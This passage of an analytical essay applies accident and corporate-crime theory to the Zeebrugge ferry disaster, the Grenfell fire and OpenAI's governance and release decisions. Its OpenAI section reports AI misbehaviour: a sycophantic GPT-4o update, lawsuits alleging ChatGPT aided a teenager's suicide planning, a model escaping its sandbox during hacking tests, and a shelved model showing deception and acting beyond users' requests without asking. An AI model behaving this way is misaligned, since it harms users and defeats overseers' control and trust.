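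Limits on debt work whatever bankers know or intend, much like Perrow's proposal to move a reactor's fuel pool to a separate site. Perrow favored this kind of remedy for finance. He saw the old separation of commercial from investment banking as a form of modularity, a design in which one part can fail without bringing down the others. But Congress repealed that separation in 1999, so structural remedies last only if the industry fails to undo them. Guillén and Suárez considered reducing both complexity and coupling, but preferred the milder plan partly because they expected financial interests to fight the stronger one and perhaps get it reversed.

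## The Zeebrugge ferry: disasters treated as crimes

On the evening of March 6, 1987, the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Douglas reports in *Master or Servant*, an article on shipping companies' liability, that it capsized within minutes and 193 people died. English prosecutors later charged the company and seven people who had worked for it with manslaughter, but won no convictions. The failed trial helped bring about a new law, which prosecutors may soon use over the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London. The trial also bears on an argument by criminologists that many so-called accidents are crimes.

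### The open doors

The assistant bosun, who was supposed to close the doors, had fallen asleep in his cabin and missed the call to his post. The chief officer was responsible for making sure the doors were closed, but he took this to mean checking that the assistant bosun was at the controls. Staying to watch the doors close would have taken him less than three minutes, but loading officers always felt under pressure to leave the berth at once. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge. He followed the company's usual practice and assumed they were closed because nobody had told him otherwise.

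The ship's bow was also unusually low. The ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach the upper car deck at high tide, so the crew had filled ballast tanks in the bow to bring the deck down. When the ferry picked up speed outside the harbor, the sea poured in.

Complexity and coupling explain little of this, because the events were simple and easy to foresee. Barry Sheen, the judge who led the official inquiry, found that the company's ships had gone to sea with doors open at least five times before. In 1985 one of its captains suggested fitting lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. The head of the technical department circulated the suggestion to managers. One asked whether the crew needed a light to tell them that the man on the doors was "awake and sober", and another pointed out that the company already paid someone to close them. When a captain asked again in 1986, a manager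 replied that he saw no need, since the seaman at the controls could watch the doors close.

Managers were much more attentive to the timetable. In August 1986 the operations manager at Zeebrugge told his staff to pressure any officer who loaded too slowly, and wrote that ships should leave 15 minutes early. The company also rejected a faster ballast pump, which would have let crews raise the bow sooner, because it considered the £25,000 cost prohibitive. It fitted the door lights to its other ships within days of the disaster.

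Sheen blamed the crew, but he thought the underlying faults lay higher up. The directors had not considered what orders they should give for the safety of their ships, and the whole company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness". He suspended the captain's and the chief officer's certificates and ordered the company to pay part of the inquiry's costs.

Neither Reason's account of bad news nor the strong form of Perrow's fits these findings well. The captains' suggestion was not filtered out before it reached the managers, who read it and joked about it. But they do not seem to have knowingly accepted the danger for profit, and by Sheen's account the directors never thought about it, so this was not executive failure in Perrow's sense. A court can still convict people of manslaughter for gross negligence, including some whom Perrow's definition leaves out.

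### Why the trial collapsed

In the fall of 1987 a coroner's jury unanimously decided that 187 of the victims had been unlawfully killed, according to Spooner's (1995) paper on the work of the bereaved families' association. The police then opened a criminal investigation. In June 1989 prosecutors charged the company, by then called P&O European Ferries, and seven people, ranging from the assistant bosun to directors.

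The company first argued that only a human being could commit manslaughter. The judge, Michael Turner, rejected this but applied a rule that gave the company nearly as much protection. Under the "identification principle", a company was guilty only if someone senior enough to embody it was personally guilty. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Manslaughter* calls such a person a "controlling mind". Few employees qualify. In Tesco v Nattrass (1971), a leading case discussed in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, Britain's highest court held that the manager of a single supermarket did not qualify.

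Turner also refused to let prosecutors add together the faults of several people. If five managers had each been somewhat careless, and together their carelessness had sunk the ship, the company was still innocent. A company was therefore harder to convict if it spread responsibility for safety more widely. The families' association pointed out that a board could protect itself completely by making none of its members responsible for safety. Sheen's findings do not suggest that the ferry company's directors had planned this, but they benefited from the rule anyway.

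The trial ended in October 1990, after 27 days. Turner told the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior individuals, and prosecutors dropped the charges against the chief officer and the assistant bosun, as the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* reported.

The identification principle was only part of the reason. Under the law at the time, prosecutors also had to prove that the risk of sailing with open doors and capsizing would have been obvious to a prudent person in each defendant's job. Captains who had worked for the company testified that it had never occurred to them. Witnesses from other shipping lines described their own precautions but did not call the company's system obviously dangerous. "It was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them," Turner said. The captain's lawyer added that the same procedures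 had worked on 60,000 crossings.

This evidence is hard to reconcile with the requests for warning lights, though a captain could worry about open doors without imagining that the ship would capsize. It also shows how Vaughan's normalization of deviance can work as a defense in court. Safe crossings had reassured the ferry's officers, much as safe landings had reassured NASA's engineers. If a whole industry comes to see a danger as ordinary, a court that relies on the industry's opinion to decide whether the danger was obvious will find nobody guilty. Abolishing the identification principle would therefore not have been enough to secure a conviction.

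The first company convicted of manslaughter in England was OLL, a tiny firm that ran an activity center. In 1993 four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, and in 1994 a jury convicted both OLL and its managing director, Peter Kite. Two former instructors had warned Kite in writing about safety at the center. Because the company was so small, prosecutors could easily show who had received the warning and who could have acted on it.

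### The case for calling them crimes

Tombs and Whyte (2007), in *Safety Crimes*, argue that such deaths belong in criminology. They define a safety crime as an employer's breach of safety law, and they try to trace deaths and injuries at work back to decisions in the boardroom. They think political, legal and social habits combine to hide these crimes. Readers who search newspapers and television listings for crimes by corporations, they say, will find few, mostly reported as financial scandals, and even fewer that involve safety.

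Tombs and Whyte object to the word "accident" because it suggests an isolated event that nobody chose, even when an employer broke the law to save money. They similarly object that safety management treats the breach as a technical lapse that better systems can correct. On this view, Reason's model has the same fault as the word "accident", since both describe the weakness and omit the offense.

Tombs and Whyte also criticize cooperative regulation, in which inspectors advise and persuade employers and prosecute only as a last resort. Britain's version goes back to a 1972 report by a committee under Alfred Robens, which led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. The committee thought that employers and workers largely shared an interest in safety, and that criminal law was a poor tool for most breaches. Robens chaired the National Coal Board in 1966, when one of its waste tips slid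 onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children. Tombs and Whyte argue that the interests of employers and workers conflict whenever safety costs money. Reason's model of production and protection leaves this conflict out.

In *A crisis of enforcement*, Tombs and Whyte (2008) cite evidence from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, that employers had failed in their legal duties in more than two-thirds of injuries to workers. Very few of these cases reached a court. In 2006–07 the HSE investigated 10.5 percent of reported major injuries. It did not investigate 62 percent of amputations or 91 percent of cases in which a worker was temporarily or permanently blinded. An earlier study found that 11 percent of the HSE's injury investigations ended in prosecution.

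If both rates applied in the same year, the HSE would investigate about 105 of every 1,000 reported major injuries and prosecute 12, although more than 660 would involve a breach of the law. Employers also reported only about a quarter of the nonfatal injuries they had to report.

However, British safety law requires employers to do whatever is reasonably practicable, and an employer can break it without intending to or noticing. The two-thirds figure therefore does not show how often anyone put profit first. Tombs and Whyte go too far when they compare deaths at work with murders. They raise the HSE's total of 241 workers killed in 2006–07 to at least 1,400 deaths, but at least 1,000 of those are road deaths involving people driving for work. Nobody has shown how many of those deaths an employer could have prevented.

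Better evidence comes from a 2006 audit by the HSE itself, which reviewed 126 randomly chosen investigations. Inspectors had prosecuted in seven, and the auditors thought they should have done so in 19. The cases they thought inspectors had wrongly failed to prosecute included a death and six major injuries. The regulator was therefore too lenient by its own standards, though its auditors thought most of the cases did not call for prosecution.

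Whyte says in the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Crisis of enforcement* that prosecutions fell by 49 percent between 2001–02 and 2005–06. The number of frontline inspectors fell by only about 5 percent over roughly the same period, so a shortage of inspectors cannot be the main explanation. A deliberate turn away from prosecution is more likely.

The decline has apparently continued. O'Neill (2025), in *Flatlining*, an article in the campaigning magazine *Hazards*, says inspections and prosecutions are both "in freefall", while about 18,000 workers a year are killed or seriously injured. It also quotes the HSE's chief executive, who says employee deaths have fallen by about 85 percent in 50 years. This fall is the best argument for cooperative regulation, but Britain also closed most of its coal mines and much of its heavy industry in those years, so deaths would have fallen under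 almost any policy.

### Punishment and silence

Reason and Dekker have a serious objection to calls for more prosecution. Operators know about mistakes and near misses that nobody else saw. If reporting these can lead to dismissal or prison, operators will keep quiet, and the organization will not learn about the danger until someone dies. The threat of punishment also does little to prevent slips, because nobody chooses to make one.

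In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers from punishment for most incidents they reported. Reports rose from 15 in the year before the law to 980 in the first year after it. This is strong evidence that fear of punishment suppresses reporting, although it does not show that flying became safer.

Companies use the same argument on behalf of managers. When New South Wales began prosecuting mine managers as well as mining companies, the industry objected that this hindered investigations, made managers defensive and discouraged people from taking the job.

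The argument is weaker for directors, who mostly receive warnings rather than give them. The ferry captains were not afraid to write to the managers ashore, and did so more than once. The managers did nothing, so protecting the captains further would have achieved little. Managers have more reason to take a memo seriously if they might have to explain in court why they laughed at it. Directors also decide budgets and timetables over weeks or months, with advice, so the threat of punishment is more likely to influence them than to prevent a slip on the car deck.

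A director who fears prosecution may still ask for fewer written reports, or have them sent through lawyers to keep them confidential. The law encourages this if prosecutors must prove that the director knew of a danger, because ignorance is then a good defense. These precautions offer much less protection if prosecutors need only prove that a competent director would have known.

Reason proposed a "substitution test" for deciding whom to blame. An investigator asks whether a different person with the same training would probably have done the same in that situation. If so, blame is inappropriate. The test is fair to a tired seaman, but it works badly for directors when the standards of a whole industry are low. Turner's similar test of obviousness cleared the whole company.

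Nobody has shown that prosecuting directors prevents disasters, either. Vaughan objects that punishment deters only people who see that they are doing wrong, and the ferry managers saw nothing wrong in what they did. A useful study would compare how companies in one industry dealt with their employees' warnings before and after prosecutors charged a director of one of those companies.

### The 2007 Act

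In 1996 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, proposed an offense of "corporate killing". A jury would judge the company's management as a whole, without first having to identify a guilty director. The commission used the ferry disaster as its example and thought a jury could probably have convicted the company under its proposal. Marson and Ferris (2019) explain in *Corporate Manslaughter* that the commission's reports led to a statutory offense, but that Parliament took 11 years to create it. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 came into force in April 2008.

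Under the Act, an organization is guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death and falls far below what people could reasonably expect. Jurors may consider whether its attitudes and accepted practices encouraged the failure. A bad safety culture can therefore count as evidence against the company rather than its workers, which answers part of Silbey's complaint.

Parliament added a requirement, which the commission had not proposed, that senior managers must have played a substantial part in the failure. This again makes it harder to convict a company that leaves safety to junior staff, although prosecutors can now add together the faults of several senior managers. A court can impose an unlimited fine and order the company to correct the fault and publicize its conviction. The Act provides no penalty for individuals, so directors can go to prison only if they are convicted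 of a separate offense.

Cotswold Geotechnical, a firm with eight employees, was the first company convicted, in 2011, after a trench collapsed on a young geologist. In the first ten years prosecutors won roughly two dozen convictions, nearly all of small or medium-sized firms. Lawmakers had changed the rule because large companies escaped it, so this is a poor record.

Much of the old approach survived in the 2012 case against Lion Steel, brought after a worker fell through a factory roof. Prosecutors also charged three directors, and the sentencing judge, Gilbart, said the case against the company was in effect the case against them. The company pleaded guilty and was fined £480,000, but none of the directors was convicted. The guilty pleas over Millstone had also placed the blame on the company rather than its leaders.

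Outside manslaughter, the identification principle lasted longer. The Law Commission's *Corporate criminal liability* describes a later options paper on reform that influenced government legislation. Since late 2023, a company has been liable for fraud and other economic crimes that a senior manager commits while acting within his authority, even if he is not a controlling mind. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend this rule to all crimes. The change makes a company liable for the crimes of more of its employees, but prosecutors must still find one person who is guilty of the whole offense.

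### Grenfell Tower

On June 14, 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a public housing block in west London, and killed 72 people. Contractors had recently covered the building with panels with a flammable plastic core. In 2024 the final report of a public inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation. It also found that the government had known of the danger from such panels by 2016 but had not acted. These findings are much closer to Perrow's idea of a knowing choice than anything Sheen found, although an inquiry does not apply a criminal court's standard of proof.

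The inquiry faced a direct conflict between blame and learning. Witnesses threatened to stay silent for fear of prosecution. They testified after the attorney general promised in 2020 that prosecutors would not use what witnesses said at the hearings against them. The inquiry could therefore learn from them while prosecutors remained free to charge them on other evidence. But the police waited for the inquiry's findings before completing their files, so the bereaved waited years longer for a decision on charges.

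On September 30, 2026, police said they had asked prosecutors to consider charges over the Grenfell fire, including corporate manslaughter and gross negligence manslaughter, according to The Star's *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026). The police files cover 20 companies and organizations and 54 individuals. Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people* reports that possible offenses also include fraud and misconduct in public office.

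Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* reports that lawyers expect the cases to be difficult because there are many possible defendants and the chains of responsibility are complex. Responsibility for the ferry disaster was spread within one company, but at Grenfell it was spread among manufacturers, designers, builders, a landlord and officials, and each can blame another. The 2007 Act lets a jury combine the faults of senior managers within one organization but not across several, so prosecutors must prove a gross failure by each organization they charge. For any fraud, they will probably also have to rely on the old identification principle, because the 2023 reform came after the fire.

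The organizations under investigation include the housing ministry and the local council, Kensington and Chelsea, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026). The Act covers public bodies but excludes decisions about public policy, such as how to divide public money. Prosecutors might therefore find it harder to hold the ministry responsible for weak building rules than to hold a contractor responsible for breaking them. They have said they will decide on charges before the fire's tenth anniversary in June 2027.

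## OpenAI: warnings, releases and control of the company

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed Perrow's theory mostly in its 1984 form and have largely left out his argument about power. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argued that AI systems are opaque, that they act too fast for people to stop an error, and that automatic safeguards add parts that can fail in their own ways. He noted that developers with a deadline may find it inconvenient to report small anomalies, and that rivals in a race may cut back on safety even if they are nominally committed to it, but he treated these as pressures on everyone and did not ask who owns the systems or profits from them. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) also works with complexity and coupling, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats Maas's list of causes. Dietterich (2018), in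 *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, starts from Perrow but turns to his rivals, advising anyone who uses AI for dangerous work to become a high-reliability organization. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) combines Perrow with Leveson's engineering approach to safety. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is a partial exception, since it mentions that Perrow's 1999 edition blamed Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl on managers rather than on technology.

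OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a good test of that argument. Its founders worried about concentrated power and set limits on profit, and lawsuits and departing employees have since revealed how its leaders made some decisions. As in the Millstone case, a decision counts as executive failure if top executives made it, their staff had warned them, they understood the danger, and the decision caused harm or a serious risk of harm.

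### Who controls OpenAI

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that its primary duty was to humanity. Training large models cost far more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in. Microsoft became the largest investor.

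On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out gave up their seats.

The board had the legal authority to remove Altman, but it could not run a company without staff, money or Microsoft's computers. Many employees also had a financial reason to want him back, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But the directors had told the staff almost nothing about what Altman had done, so employees could reasonably have thought the board reckless. The episode is good evidence that the nonprofit's control was weak in practice. But it is unclear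 how far the dispute concerned safety, so the episode does little to show that financial interests overrode safety concerns.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the investigation but not the full report. The summary attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Two months later Helen Toner, one of the directors who had left, said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be true if the directors dismissed Altman because they distrusted what he told them, including about safety.

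In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would end the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and abolished the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

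The foundation still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety and security committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can stop the release of a model. Under the terms agreed with Delaware, the company's directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety questions. BP's board, by contrast, had required its chief executive to weigh safety by its effect on shareholder value.

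These are real powers, but the people who hold them have reasons not to use them. The foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. If stopping a release cut the company's value by 10 percent, the foundation would lose about $13 billion for its charitable work. At first, the two boards also had the same members, except for Kolter, who could only observe the company's meetings.

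Most decisions about risk begin below the board. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards for the most capable models. OpenAI's leadership can approve the advice or overrule it, as Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the board's committee oversees the decision. Even when leadership rejects the advice, the process should leave a record of it.

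### What Musk's lawsuit disclosed

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a competing AI company. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and Altman, claiming they had betrayed the nonprofit mission he had donated money to support. The case forced OpenAI's leaders to testify and hand over private papers, much as the lawsuits over Millstone had opened Northeast's files.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, voted to dismiss Altman. He testified in October 2025 that before the vote he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he acknowledged relying on secondhand accounts. Lawyers also obtained private notes in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, worried in 2017 that professing commitment to the nonprofit would turn out to be a lie if the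 founders switched to a for-profit company a few months later. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes selectively and that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company under his control.

A jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The papers from the suit are still useful evidence, but a competitor's lawyers chose which ones to emphasize, and they were trying to prove that promises about ownership had been broken. The papers support Perrow's claim that a few people at the top decide who controls a risky technology, but they contain much less about whether those people knowingly released something dangerous.

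In 2025 Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter and Altman's biographer, described an incident that bears more directly on that question. She reported that Altman told Murati the legal department had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go before the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying so. If Hagey's account is right, the chief executive tried to skip a safety review, which meets the test of a decision at the top. The incident does not meet the other three tests, because nobody has shown that staff warned Altman of a danger in this model, that he knew of one, or that the model did harm. The missing records are Altman's messages to the legal department and the safety board's file on the model.

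### The update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT for most users. The new version flattered users and agreed with them excessively, which AI researchers call sycophancy. It endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

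OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users often prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI concluded that the new score had weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that measured sycophancy. It chose the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update. In its post-mortem, OpenAI called this "the wrong call" and promised that concerns about a model's behavior could block future launches even without numbers to support them.

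The Challenger engineers had similarly judged that something was wrong but had no charts to prove it. The decision also fits Reason's account of why managers favor production. Managers could quickly and easily see evidence that users liked the product, but the evidence of danger was a vague unease among a few people.

OpenAI's own post-mortem is more favourable to the company than a later report in the *New York Times*. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly identified sycophancy, although some had been concerned about changes in tone. In November 2025 the *Times* reported that members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's personality had noticed the excessive validation before the launch and had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Employees told the newspaper that the update had done well on a measure of how likely users were to come back. If the people who approved the launch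 had read the Slack discussion, they had a much clearer warning than the post-mortem implies.

One of the four tests is clearly met, since staff gave a warning and OpenAI admits that it weighed their doubts. The test of a decision at the top is unproven, because the post-mortem does not give the names or ranks of the people who approved the launch. The test of knowledge is not met on the public evidence. OpenAI knew of the problem in general, since it had already told its models in published guidelines not to be sycophantic, but it may have mistaken this case for a matter of style. On the test of harm, the company acknowledged that such behavior can raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional dependence, but nobody has shown how much damage the update did in the few days it was available. The Slack messages and the record of the launch decision would settle most of these points.

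### The computing power promised to the safety team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than they are. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. Computing power is the scarcest resource at an AI company, and the chips a safety team uses cannot also train or run a product, so production competed with protection unusually directly.

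The promise was smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI spread the 20 percent evenly over the four years, the team would get 5 percent of the company's 2023 computing power each year. If total computing power grew tenfold, even the full 20 percent would be only 2 percent of the new total.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to 20 percent.

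This case meets more of the tests than the GPT-4o update does. Senior leaders decide how to divide computing power among teams, and Leike, who ran the team with Sutskever, had told them that the team was getting too little. The company's leaders also understood the danger in general terms, and had written about it more explicitly than BP's executives ever did about Texas City. OpenAI's announcement of the team had warned that superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction, and Altman had signed a public statement to that effect.

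But believing that AI could be catastrophic is different from knowing that giving one team fewer chips would make a catastrophe more likely. The leaders could have thought that the team would not use more chips well, or that safety work elsewhere in the company mattered more. The decision also does not meet the test of harm, since the team was studying systems that did not yet exist. OpenAI's logs of computing use would show what the team received, and the team's written requests and the replies would show who refused them and why. Without these records, the evidence shows that OpenAI broke, or at least badly neglected, a promise, but does not prove an executive failure.

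The departures also revealed why former employees had said so little. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of *Vox* reported that OpenAI asked people who left to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April, refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Altman said he had not known about the threat to the shares and was embarrassed by it. *Vox* then published company documents that contained the provision and his signature. OpenAI dropped the practice and released former employees from most of the agreements.

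A chief executive may sign documents without reading every clause, so Altman's signature does not prove that he was lying. But someone at OpenAI had designed a penalty for speaking. At BP, by contrast, no document suggested that anyone had set up the filtering of reports to hide the truth. Because of OpenAI's penalty, a lack of complaints from former staff before mid-2024 is weak evidence that they had none.

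### Lawsuits over harm to users

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. In November, lawyers filed seven more suits in California on behalf of other users or their families. Four concerned suicides, and the other three involved people who said ChatGPT had caused or worsened delusions or other mental harm. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. It told the court that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

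The Raine complaint is relevant to executive failure because it accuses Altman by name. It alleges that OpenAI moved the original launch of GPT-4o forward to May 13, 2024, a day before Google presented its new AI products, and cut months of planned safety testing to one week. It also alleges that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. If the family proves these allegations, the first two tests will be met.

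Some independent evidence supports the part about testing. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that members of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressed to finish their tests within a week, and that the company had planned a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its teams but it had not cut corners. However, these tests were designed to detect catastrophic abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, so a longer round of them might have revealed nothing about how the model would treat a suicidal teenager over several months.

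The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's automatic moderation system flagged 377 of Raine's messages for content about self-harm. This would be damning if a person had read them, but a stored flag does not show that an executive was warned. The company could detect the danger but had no procedure for acting on it, which resembles one of Reason's latent conditions. The flags could still count heavily in a negligence case, where a court asks what a careful company would have done.

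The cause of the deaths is in dispute. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations that included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users it then reported. Some of them will die by suicide whatever ChatGPT tells them, and it may have helped others to stay alive. Even transcripts in which the model gave terrible answers cannot show whether it raises or lowers the number of suicides overall. OpenAI could help to answer that question by giving outside researchers access to anonymous data on conversations before and after changes to its safeguards.

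The suits have not yet shown that any of the four tests is met. Their main value may be the evidence that the families' lawyers can demand, particularly the launch schedule for GPT-4o, the testers' objections, and any reply from Altman. If OpenAI settles, the public may never see that evidence. The evidence in the Millstone lawsuits survived largely because two expert witnesses wrote a book.

### The model OpenAI held back

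The best evidence against a charge of executive failure comes from 2026. That summer, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and reached outside systems while staff were testing its hacking skills. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the pause covered the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward.

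OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for caution. Early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in the company's framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to sell the model. OpenAI therefore paused partly to follow its own rules, which BP had failed to do at Texas City.

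OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, less than four weeks after that statement. The framework allows a release once safeguards have reduced the risk enough. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation would show whether OpenAI's leaders followed the group's advice on when the safeguards were sufficient.

On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026), attributed the decision to concerns researchers had raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with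 them first. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, added that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which is useful to customers but makes unauthorized behavior more likely.

The staff gave a warning, and the company's leaders evidently understood it, so the second and third tests are met. The leaders then did the opposite of Northeast's executives and gave up a product launch. OpenAI has not said who made the final decision, so we cannot tell whether the first test is met. The fourth is not met, at least for customers. It is unclear from the published accounts whether OpenAI's staff kept using the model inside the company, where a deceptive model could also do damage.

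The more OpenAI gave up by making this decision, the stronger the decision is as evidence of the company's priorities. OpenAI already had a strong model on sale, and demand was so heavy that it had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company short of computing power loses less by postponing a new product. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, so the delay lasted weeks. Releasing a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions would also have been a commercial risk.

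The announcement came after the sandbox escape and a series of public warnings and resignations, and one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Reason had observed that an accident frightens managers into restoring some of the safety margin, but they use it up again during the next quiet period. OpenAI's behavior in the second half of 2026 fits the first part of that cycle. Only a similar decision after a year without incidents, with a competitor ahead, would show that the company had escaped the second part.

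None of this proves that OpenAI's motives were commercial. After the warning, the leaders could still have released the model, perhaps with a reassuring report. Perrow's argument also allows for executives who care about safety. He predicts that they will protect the public when this is in their interest, and public pressure, a scarce supply of chips and fear of a scandal all gave them an interest in doing so. The minutes of the release decision would help separate these reasons, especially if they recorded what the leaders expected the delay to cost.

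OpenAI says the change goes beyond a single decision. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, stated that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. This is plausible, but outsiders can check it only by comparing planned release dates with actual ones. GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare case in which the planned date became public.

OpenAI has also made a proposal that could produce better records. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argued that developers should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. A full "safety case", as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI called this an aspiration and thought it would be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI. Evidence of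 what leaders had been told before they went ahead was missing for Davis-Besse and Lehman. Even an imperfect document would put this on record at OpenAI, but it would also give the company's leaders a reason to keep the worst news out of it.

Competition limits what any one company will give up. Siddiqui reported that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI has since promised to argue for international standards on when development should slow or stop. This supports Maas's point about races, since even a leader who wants to slow down may fear that a less careful rival will take the lead. But OpenAI helped to start this race, and its launches push other companies to hurry, so its executives cannot blame competition alone for their choices.

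### David Robinson's resignation

By early October 2026, soon after OpenAI shelved the model, David Robinson, who had led the writing of the company's safety reports, had resigned and called its culture "broken", according to the trade publication Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Robinson is a better witness than most because the person who writes a safety report sees both what the testers found and what the company publishes. But former employees may be bitter, as some of Perrow's witnesses on Challenger may have been, and "culture" is a vague accusation. Silbey's objection to the word applies to critics as well as to companies, since blaming a broken culture doesn't identify who is responsible. The four tests apply to decisions, and this charge is not about a particular one. None of the tests can be judged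 without a specific release, a warning and a person who received it.

The reply is equally hard to assess. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra confirms that OpenAI sometimes slows down, but a company can hold back one model and still mistreat people who raise concerns about another. Sagan found that the military's log books from the Cuban missile crisis were more alarming than its official reports. If researchers had the drafts of OpenAI's safety reports, they could compare them with the published versions in the same way.

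## Anthropic: a company structure meant to resist profit

Perrow complained that corporate boards in effect appoint themselves and that outsiders have no vote. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021 and designed it with a similar worry in mind. People who own no part of the company now choose most of its directors. Anthropic has also published each version of its safety policy, so readers can check whether its promises have changed as it has grown.

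### Trustees who own no shares

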